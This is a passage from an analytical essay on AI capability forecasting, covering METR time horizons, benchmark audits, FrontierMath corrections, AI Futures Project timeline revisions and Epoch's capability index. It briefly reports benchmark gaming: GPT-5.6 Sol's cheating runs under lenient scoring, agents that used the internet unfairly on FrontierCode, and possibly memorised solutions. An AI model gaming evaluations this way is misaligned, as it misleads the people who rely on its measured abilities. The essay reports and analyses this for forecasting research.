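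The horizons are approximate. SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths, and a two-minute horizon is shorter than most of its tasks, so the fitted curve has to extrapolate. The ratio between the horizons under the two standards is more informative than their values in minutes.

### One attempt without feedback

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent submitted its work once, while human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. A fairer comparison would measure how long each takes to get a patch ready when both can respond to reviews. Agents might do much better under those conditions, particularly when the reviewer only asks for shorter code or a missing document.

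Reviewers' personal preferences also matter, but disagreement over finishing touches doesn't explain most of the gap between agents' test scores and their review scores. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, yet they rated 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR repeated its analysis using that 80% rating as the pass mark for agents, their scores were still roughly half their test scores, and the trend was still about 10 points a year slower.

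METR expects better instructions to solve many of the problems with quality and style. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives agents such instructions. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, developed the benchmark. Maintainers wrote the tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution, and each prompt includes the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as essential.

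The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In one task, it had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was correct, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the patch failed.

Guidelines in the prompt clearly don't remove every problem. The published results don't include a score from tests alone or a run without the guidelines, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap instructions close. They also don't yet provide a long trend. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version gives a score of zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, and Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

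On GitHub, developers submit patches as pull requests, which maintainers close for many reasons. A change in the acceptance rate could therefore reflect busier maintainers instead of better or worse code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. But *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes by agents and found that the most common reason was loss of relevance. In 17.3% of cases the pull request had been inactive for a long time, and in 5.9% another one had replaced it.

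### The criticism that benchmark tasks are unrealistic

Human review corrects the scoring but not the tasks, which critics say leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" real-world work, and that no model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messiest half. He argues that this should have been the headline result.

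He also doubts the human completion times. On issues from METR's own software, METR's engineers worked 5 to 18 times faster than the outside professionals whose times set the length of most tasks. If such experts are the right comparison, the estimated time horizons are too long by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

Those objections mostly concern the level, but Witkin rejects the reply that all the times are wrong in the same way. He argues that experts may save proportionally more time on long tasks, which would narrow the range of task lengths and flatten the trend. As a rough test, suppose experts are 5 times faster on the shortest tasks and 18 times faster on the longest, with the ratio rising evenly between them. The suite's range of 13.3 doublings would shrink by 1.85 doublings, and the long-run doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 240 days. The effect on a trend over one or two years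 could be larger.

Some of his evidence points the other way. He quotes METR's finding that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Removing that fixed overhead would shorten short tasks by a larger proportion than long ones, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. He also estimates that about a third of the software task families he could identify have public solutions. These would distort the slope if newer models had memorised more of them, but he doesn't measure whether they had.

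METR agrees that its tasks are unrepresentative in several ways. On its tracker, METR calls them much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work and says its human completion times are like those of a new hire or freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors writes in METR's January 2026 note that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. He considers the long-run slope more important than any one model's exact horizon.

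The same note gives a reason why the slope could also be wrong. Developers train models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade, and automatically scored benchmarks resemble those tasks. If this training improves test results faster than documentation, design and judgement, the gap between passing tests and satisfying a reviewer will widen. In its 2025 study, METR considered it possible that these other skills were improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point, and that language models could become good enough at judging quality to help train agents to produce it.

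## How corrections move forecast dates

A forecast that extends a capability trend depends on the present level of capability, its rate of growth, the shape of the curve and the level required. Benchmark audits mainly correct the present level and the growth rate. The shape of the curve and the required level depend mostly on the forecaster's judgement, and they can move the forecast date just as far.

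### From 12 hours to 2,000 hours

This example uses a milestone of a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The starting point is 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon after METR corrected its curve fit. Reaching the milestone would take log₂(2,000 / 12), or about 7.4, doublings. METR's January 2026 doubling times were 89 days for the trend starting in 2024, 131 days for the trend starting in 2023 and 196 days for the trend starting in 2019. The dates in the table count from the model's release in February 2026.

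| Doubling time | Wait from 12 hours | Date | Wait from 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.80 years | November 2027 | 2.04 years |
| 131 days | 2.65 years | September 2028 | 3.01 years |
| 196 days | 3.96 years | January 2030 | 4.50 years |

Halving the estimate of agents' current time horizon delays a forecast milestone by one doubling time, or three to six months. Choosing a different start date for the trend can move the milestone by more than two years. Lengthening the doubling time from 131 to 196 days causes the same delay as finding that Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon is 57 minutes instead of 12 hours.

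Measurement uncertainty moves the milestone date a lot, but less than the choice among the three doubling times does. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. With a doubling time of 131 days, the ends of that interval put the milestone 3.1 and 1.8 years away.

The rate therefore matters more for a distant milestone. With 7.4 doublings to go, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by 0.74 of a doubling time, as much as misjudging the present level by a factor of 1.67. The present level matters more for a near milestone. A 16-hour horizon is only 0.4 doublings above 12 hours, so a 10% error in the doubling time moves that date by four to eight days, while halving the present level delays it by 89 to 196 days.

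A large enough level error matters however far off the milestone is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's data show for its own research tasks. The article accepts that exponential growth makes up such gaps, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. But seven doublings are nearly all the growth needed to get from 12 to 2,000 hours. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 33 delays the 2,000-hour milestone by 1.8 years, and a factor of 100 delays it by 2.4 years.

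### Known corrections applied to the milestone

The next table applies several corrections to the same milestone, using a doubling time of 131 days unless the correction changes it. Researchers measured some of these corrections on one model or benchmark, so applying them here means assuming that they change the present level by the same factor.

| Correction | Input that changes | Shift in the date |
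|---|---|---|
| Removing seven faulty tasks | Level rises by 28% | 47 days earlier |
| Fixing the curve-fit penalty | Level falls from 14.5 to 12 hours, doubling time lengthens by about 5% | 84 days later |
| Adjusting for noisy human times | Level falls from 12 hours to 7h38m | 85 days later |
| Requiring maintainers' approval instead of passed tests | Level falls by a factor of 6.3 | 348 days later |
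| Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as successes | Level rises from 11.3 to over 270 hours | about 600 days earlier, or more |
| Replacing TH1 with TH1.1, trend since 2023 | Doubling time falls from 165 to 131 days | 251 days earlier |

A small change in the growth rate can move a forecast date by weeks. The curve-fit correction delays the date by 84 days, of which 36 come from the lower starting level and 48 from a doubling time that is only about 5% longer.

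The new task suite had a similar but larger effect. Its revisions to the models' horizons together moved the milestone by more than eight months, even though METR found that individual models' revised horizons generally stayed within their old confidence intervals. A forecaster looking at one model at a time would have seen little reason to revise the forecast.

Most of the level corrections move forecast dates by weeks or a few months. Lenient scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol moves them far more, but the resulting 270-hour figure is not a reliable measurement. The corrections also interact, so the shifts can't simply be added together.

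### Whether each doubling gets faster

The calculations so far assume that every doubling takes the same time. If each one takes r times as long as the one before, the wait for n doublings is

D · (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

where D is the length of the first doubling. With r = 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the 131-day case falls from 2.65 years to 1.94. If each takes 10% more, it rises to 3.66 years.

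| First doubling | Each 10% shorter | All the same | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.32 years | 1.80 years | 2.49 years |
| 131 days | 1.94 years | 2.65 years | 3.66 years |
| 196 days | 2.90 years | 3.96 years | 5.48 years |

When r is below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into a limited time. With r = 0.9 and a first doubling of 131 days, the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years. The argument for such a curve is that an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have no finite time horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point before then. METR's January 2026 note calls this a good argument.

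The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model with a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes. According to the note, there is little data for setting this parameter, and changing it can move the model's date for the first AI able to replace a company's programmers from 2028 to 2050. None of the benchmark corrections in the table above moves a forecast date by close to 22 years.

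Past results are a poor guide to the shape of the trend in time horizons. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data that compared two definitions of the 80% horizon also fitted four curves to the TH1.1 results: a steady exponential, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four predicted passes and failures about equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067, but their forecasts were very different. The curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon.

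A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 should count against some of these curves. The reanalysis was then extended to all of METR's models, and the four curves still fit almost equally well, but the extra data showed a bend in the trend that no single smooth curve followed well.

METR's estimated doubling time gets shorter as the start date gets later. Either an accelerating curve or a single change of speed around 2024 would produce this bend. If the curve is accelerating, the next doublings should take less than 89 days, but if the speed changed only once, they should take about 89 days for as long as the cause of the change lasts.

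The forum post *METR Time Horizons* takes the second view. It estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If horizons doubled every 89 days for one year and every 196 days after that, they would reach the 2,000-hour milestone in 2.76 years. That is only about 40 days later than with a steady doubling time of 131 days, although the two curves look quite different before then.

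*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included an accelerating curve on which the 80% horizon reached about four hours at the end of that year. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August, a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called the result strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would reach at least eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. No model on METR's chart did, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only months later than on the curve.

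Going from 25 minutes to four hours takes 3.3 doublings, and METR added the two models to its tracker 275 days apart, so the doubling time was 84 days. Between those dates, METR changed the suite and corrected the curve fit. The correction raised most 80% horizons, so the true growth was probably somewhat slower. The result fits either a steady, fast exponential or acceleration.

Newsroom America reports that some capabilities in METR's latest update, from November 2026, are still improving exponentially. This is evidence that the trend had not already levelled off, but it doesn't settle whether the trend is steady or gently accelerating, because the two would look almost the same over a few months.

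### METR's six-month projection

METR made a forecast in November 2025 that has since come due. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wanted to know how capable OpenAI's models could become in the next six months if the trend held, and whether that would be dangerous. It therefore projected an upper bound rather than a most likely value:

1. METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
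2. It extended each growth rate forward from that horizon, but moved the starting point 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below.

The projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, assuming no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR thought most reasonable variations on the method would stay below 20 hours and used 20 hours as its bound for judging risk. It considered even that level too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

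METR added GPT-5.4 to its tracker on 10 April. The model's scores, reported second-hand, are 5.7 hours under strict scoring and 13 hours under lenient scoring. Both are below the bound: the strict score is 42% of it, and the lenient score is 25 minutes short.

The forecast should be tested against the strict score, because METR had projected from strict scores. A projection from lenient scores would have started at 3 hours 48 minutes instead of 2 hours 45 minutes. With the same growth, its bound would have been about 18.5 hours, which the lenient score also meets. Comparing a lenient result with a strict projection makes the forecast look much closer to failure than it was.

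A cautious upper bound is easy to meet, so meeting it is weak evidence about the trend. The growth rate is more informative. The increase from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5.7 hours is 1.08 doublings in the 142 days between METR's two publications, or one every 132 days. At the time, METR was comparing a trend that doubled every seven months with one that doubled every four. Over 142 days, the slower trend would have given about 4.3 hours and the faster about 6.1, so GPT-5.4 was closer to the faster trend. However, METR changed both the suite and the curve fit during those months, and an uncertainty of a factor of two in either score is enough to cover both trends.

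The test also covers only models that METR measured. The 60-day shift was meant to allow for unreleased models, whose horizons outsiders can't check. On its tracker, METR lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon and warns readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models.

The test excludes Claude Opus 4.6 because METR projected growth only for OpenAI's models. In February, METR estimated the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, above the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, and in March it corrected the estimate to 12 hours, below the bound. A forecaster who had applied the bound to every developer would have recorded a failure in February and a success two weeks later.

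GPT-5.6 Sol came after the period ended. In June its horizon was still only 11.3 hours under strict scoring, but more than 260 hours under lenient scoring, over 13 times the 20-hour safety bound. Whether a similar projection had held for that model would depend only on the scoring rule.

### Forecasts that progress overtook

Other trend forecasts have predicted slower progress than occurred. According to METR's January 2026 note, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. They would have grown about 2.4-fold at the paper's long-run doubling time of 212 days, and about 3.8-fold at its 143-day estimate for 2024 models. The long-run trend underestimated growth mainly because the rate had changed, and no plausible correction to the starting level would have made up the difference.

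On 14 January 2026, Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being below roughly 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because recent growth might be faster. By 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result of about 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative.

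Part of Cotra's surprise may have come from noise in the measurement. The estimates rose from five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, or one doubling every two months. With METR's noise-adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the rate is one doubling every four months, which was already the pace of the faster trend. The comparison is imperfect because noise may have raised Claude Opus 4.5's estimate too. Cotra also didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

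The forecast for a slower trend, time horizons without written reasoning, was also too slow. *Think Fast* had predicted that these horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. Even eight minutes exceeds the 2028 prediction, though the exact lead is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra is close to saturating the tasks.

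### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons when it changes its forecast dates, so readers can ask how much a benchmark revision contributed. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

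The group gives several reasons in the update. It switched to TH1.1 and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

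The group doesn't say how much each reason contributed to the change, but assuming steady exponential growth gives a rough idea of their relative size. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and uses a year of 2,000 working hours.

| Doubling time | Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.3 | 68 months |
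| 4 months | 3 years | 12.3 | 49 months |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 10.7 | 59 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.7 | 43 months |

Together, Kokotajlo's two changes shorten the wait by 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for 6 to 9 of those months, depending on which change is applied first, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the rest. His published median moved by only about 18 months and is earlier than the date in the table's last row, because the group's model includes acceleration.

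The doubling time shortened for three reasons: the new suite, new models that continued the fast trend, and the group's further analysis of existing data. TH1.1 shortened METR's recent doubling times by 18% to 21%. If the forecasters had applied that full reduction to their own estimates, it would account for roughly half of Kokotajlo's 25 months. It could also account for nearly all of Lifland's 18% cut in doubling time.

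These estimates are generous because, where the causes overlap, they attribute the whole effect to the suite and none to the other two reasons. Based on the published evidence, the suite could account for anywhere from very little to about half of Kokotajlo's revision. The group could narrow that range by rerunning its April model with the old suite and everything else unchanged.

The required level is also hard to determine. In an exchange about why the two forecasters disagree, the AI Futures Project mentions Kokotajlo's view that an Automated Coder needs to handle only tasks long enough to reach "escape velocity", where its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it needs to do. Outside the explicit parameters, the forecasters seem to differ most in their intuitions about where coding agents are heading, which a benchmark audit can't correct.

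By August, the group relied less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the method's weaknesses huge. Their reasons are that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree about how strongly growth will accelerate. They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

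The uplift method still needs a present level, a rate, a shape and a required level. Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speed-up were 1.2, the speed-up minus one would start at 0.2, and the wait would be 33 months. An error in the present level can therefore matter more here than in the time-horizon calculation, because subtracting one magnifies small differences when the speed-up is low. The AI Futures Project found that all three methods gave similar dates, but acknowledged that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs.

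Lifland also allowed for mistakes that nobody had found yet. For that reason, he had chosen 2030 for a similar milestone when an earlier model gave December 2028. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate, and he again added time to the model's output, though less than before.

The next surprise moved forecasts earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These dates can't be compared directly with April's, which were for replacing programmers.

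The biggest reason the forecast dates moved was a study of Anthropic, not a new time horizon. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In the group's most aggressive model, the AI-driven speed-up this implied had less than a 4% chance.

Such a finding changes the growth rate a forecaster uses. If the time horizon was doubling every 131 days before the speed-up, and then grew faster by the same factor as progress at Anthropic, it would reach 2,000 hours in 2.0 years at 1.3 times the old speed, 1.3 years at twice the speed and 0.9 years at three times. The uncertainty in the estimated speed-up therefore moves the date by more than a year.

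Outsiders can't audit this input the way they can audit a benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra asking for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". When a forecast relies heavily on this estimate, readers can't correct any error the estimate introduces.

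### When the benchmark changes before the deadline

A forecast can be judged clearly only if its measure means the same thing at the deadline as it did at the start. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. That month, another commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best score was about 75%, up from around 64% when the scenario came out, so the forecast was wrong about the published score.

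The forecast is harder to judge as a prediction about ability, because the answer depends on an audit that OpenAI did only after the forecast came due. The audit left 418 of the 500 tasks without a known fault, and a score of 85% requires 425. If the faulty tests reject every correct solution, no agent could have reached the predicted score honestly. The best score of 74.9% would then represent 89.6% of the sound tasks, and the prediction would have come true. If the highest score an agent could honestly reach was instead 88.7%, the rescaled score is 84.4%, slightly below the forecast. Allowing for memorised answers or for tests that accept wrong solutions would lower the rescaled score further.

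OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which also causes a problem for any forecast with a later deadline. If a company stops publishing results, a forecasting question can stay unresolved even though the company's models have kept improving.

The AI Futures Project, which made the prediction, has since stopped counting it. In its August 2026 comparison of the scenario with reality, the group removed "old predictions", including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and concluded that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, up from the figure of about 65% it had used in April. It disclosed the change but didn't give the August result with the old predictions included, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from removing them.

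Forecasts of time horizons have similar problems. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 is above TH1.1's 16-hour limit. The old suite can show that a model has probably passed her lower estimate of 15 hours, but it can't distinguish 24 hours from 40. The week-long tasks that Faisal mentions from METR's November update suggest a result near or above the top of her range, but that measure didn't exist when she made the forecast.

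Questions about 80% horizons are even more sensitive to method. Suppose forecasters had been asked in early 2026 whether any model would reach an 80% horizon of one hour by the end of March. The answer depends on how the same Claude Opus 4.6 runs are analyzed. METR's standard fit after the correction gives about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the answer would be yes. Using only private tasks gives 51 minutes, which would change the answer to no, and counting every task under 15 minutes as solved gives more than two hours.

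### What to fix in advance

A forecaster can prevent most of these disputes by writing the measurement into the question. For a time horizon, that means naming the suite and its version (such as TH1.1), the success rate, and the version of the fitting code. The question should also specify whether a new suite counts if METR replaces the old one before the deadline. It could count the new suite only if the evaluator has run several of the same models on both, which is useful because the forecaster can then convert the old threshold to the new scale.

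A forecast question should also specify the scoring rule. Strict scoring is the sensible default because METR uses it, but the question should also ask for the lenient result and state how it will resolve if the two results give different answers. It should exclude estimates that the evaluator considers unreliable, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

When a benchmark score is revised, forecasters must choose whether to judge a forecast by the first published figure or the latest one. Economists face the same choice when they forecast economic growth, because statistical agencies revise their first estimates for years. Using the first figure settles the forecast quickly and permanently, but a revised figure is usually more accurate. A forecaster could score the forecast twice, using the first figure at the deadline and then any corrected figure published in the following six months. With a 13-hour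 threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass on the first figure and fail on the corrected one, which would show that the measurement had changed rather than the model.

The question should also specify which models count. METR's projection was for OpenAI, and including Anthropic could have reversed the result. The deadline should apply to the model's release date and allow a few months for testing, because METR's results can appear long after a release. If a measured horizon is above the suite's reliable range, the question can treat it as a lower bound, which could confirm "above 16 hours" but would leave "above 24 hours" unresolved.

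The list of models and the start date matter most to a forecast of the doubling time. "The doubling time in 2026" could mean a fit since 2019, 2023 or 2024, and the doubling time since 2019 is more than twice as long as the one since 2024. A forecaster who publishes the data and code behind the original estimate can rerun it after a correction and report how far the forecast date moved before adding new models. The AI Futures Project's April update changed the suite, the models and the required horizon at the same time, so nobody outside the group can now separate their effects.

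## Whether other measures confirm the trend

Forecasters who extrapolate trends can answer doubts about any one benchmark by pointing out that several measures of AI capability show rapid growth. This is largely true, although the growth rates differ. But it rules out a fault in one measure as the cause of the trend only if the measures' errors are independent, and only some of them are.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

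The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* currently lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, while its *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026. A 2023 model scores near zero on a benchmark hard enough for a 2026 model, so the index links old and new models through other models that were tested on both easy and hard benchmarks.

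The formula resembles METR's success curve. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The size of a point is arbitrary, so the index can show whether progress sped up but not how fast it is in any practical unit.

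Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). According to the same page, progress in METR's time horizons sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024. Both measures show that progress accelerated, but by different amounts. In a later edition, Epoch AI reports a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step before answering.

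When the index launched, Epoch AI noted that five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the index's rise of 14 points a year equals one doubling every 130 days, almost the same as METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. This is weak confirmation, because the conversion rate came from comparing the index with METR's time horizons.

The conversion is more useful for checking a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155 on the index, five points above GPT-5, which suggests one doubling of GPT-5's 214-minute horizon, to about 7 hours. That is much closer to METR's noise-adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes than to its standard estimate of 12 hours. The check is rough, but a rate of four points per doubling would give about 8.5 hours, which is also closer to the lower figure.

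### Cyber tasks and other domains

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. Horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. This revision is larger than any that METR's corrections have produced, which is a reason not to treat either figure as settled.

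The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, but they reached the limit of what the task suite can measure. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI gives agents only 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the cap probably lowers their scores more than those of older models and makes progress look slower.

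A separate study of offensive cybersecurity tasks by the safety research firm Lyptus Research supports a similar rate of progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that time horizons on these tasks have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours on them, a quarter of its horizon on METR's suite.

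Outside software and security, the main evidence comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons on competition mathematics, science questions and programming problems were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

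These estimates are rougher than METR's main series. Most of the benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, so METR often had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. It also had to estimate how long many of the tasks take humans. For one set of competition problems, it assumed the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the true ratio were ten and the scale stretched evenly, the measured doubling time of about three months would fall to 2.1 months.

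A time horizon makes no sense on some benchmarks. The length of a video hardly affects how often models correctly answer questions about it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job doesn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 can complete it.

| Measure | Recent growth | What can be compared with METR's trend |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, 80% horizon | Doubles every 4.2 months, by AISI's calculation | |
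| AISI's cyber tasks, 80% horizon | Doubles every 4.7 months | The rate, but not the level, because of the token cap |
| Lyptus Research's cyber tasks, 50% horizon | Doubles every 5.7 months | The rate and, roughly, the level |
| Mathematics, science and programming questions | Doubles every 2 to 6 months | The rate, roughly |
| Computer use | Similar rate | The rate, but with little data |
| Self-driving | Doubles every 20 months | Only the direction, because the method is different |
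| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | Only whether growth sped up |

The choice of domains biases the results towards fast growth. METR notes that researchers may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and that its data barely cover the skills used in management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. The first premise therefore holds for tasks that a computer can set and score but is largely untested elsewhere, and the self-driving result suggests that progress is much slower in some domains.

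### Audited benchmarks inside the index

The Epoch index includes SWE-bench Verified, which has faulty tests, and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that turned out to contain many errors. It also includes METR's time horizons, which Epoch takes directly from METR's analysis, according to its page *METR Time Horizons*. Comparing the index with METR's trend therefore partly compares METR's data with itself.

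Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

Similar rankings don't guarantee a similar trend. Many models have scores only on the old version, so Epoch AI rescales those scores to allow for the errors. It puts the error rate of the main set at 43%, which makes 57% the highest possible score. Dividing by 0.57 turns an old model's 5% into 8.8% and a newer model's 40% into 70%:

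| | Older model | Newer model | Growth in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 5% | 40% | 2.54 |
| Rescaled score | 8.8% | 70% | 3.19 |

Rescaling the scores keeps the models in the same order but increases the measured progress between them by 26%. The faulty problems made recent models look too weak, whereas cheating inflates their scores. The rescaling assumes that no model passed a faulty problem, so it overstates the gains of strong models if they sometimes did.

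Epoch AI names only the first version of FrontierMath as an example of a benchmark with a known error rate. If Epoch leaves SWE-bench Verified uncorrected, the effect on its index is probably small. Suppose the benchmark's errors cap scores at 84% and an agent can solve 95% of the valid tasks. Its reported score is about 80% instead of 95%, which lowers its log-odds by 1.57. Dividing by α, which ranges from 0.08 to 0.21 in Epoch's published examples, gives a loss of 7 to 20 index points on this benchmark alone. If the agent has scores on ten equally weighted benchmarks, its index value falls by 0.7 to 2 points. The best score rises by about 28 points in two years, so the index would understate that growth by 3% to 7%.

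Epoch has not published a test of how the slope changes when it removes either benchmark. To check the acceleration, Epoch AI resampled the models and not the benchmarks, so every sample contained the same faulty tests. Its two published tables offer an indirect check, since one predates the FrontierMath correction and the other includes it:

| Gain in index points | Earlier edition | Later edition |
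|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 24.0 | 23.1 |

Both gains shrank slightly, but growth after June 2024 is still much faster than before. The table can't show how much of the change came from FrontierMath, because Epoch also added other results between the editions.

The index's scale makes such comparisons harder because it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 exactly 20 points apart. If corrected scores reduced the estimated difference in ability between the two models, they would stay 20 points apart and every other gap on the scale would grow. A useful test would therefore be to remove one benchmark at a time, refit the index and compare the ratio of growth rates before and after 2024. Outsiders could do this because Epoch's code is public. They would need to say which edition of the index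 they used, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new statistical method for it on 4 November 2026.

### How shared errors weaken the argument

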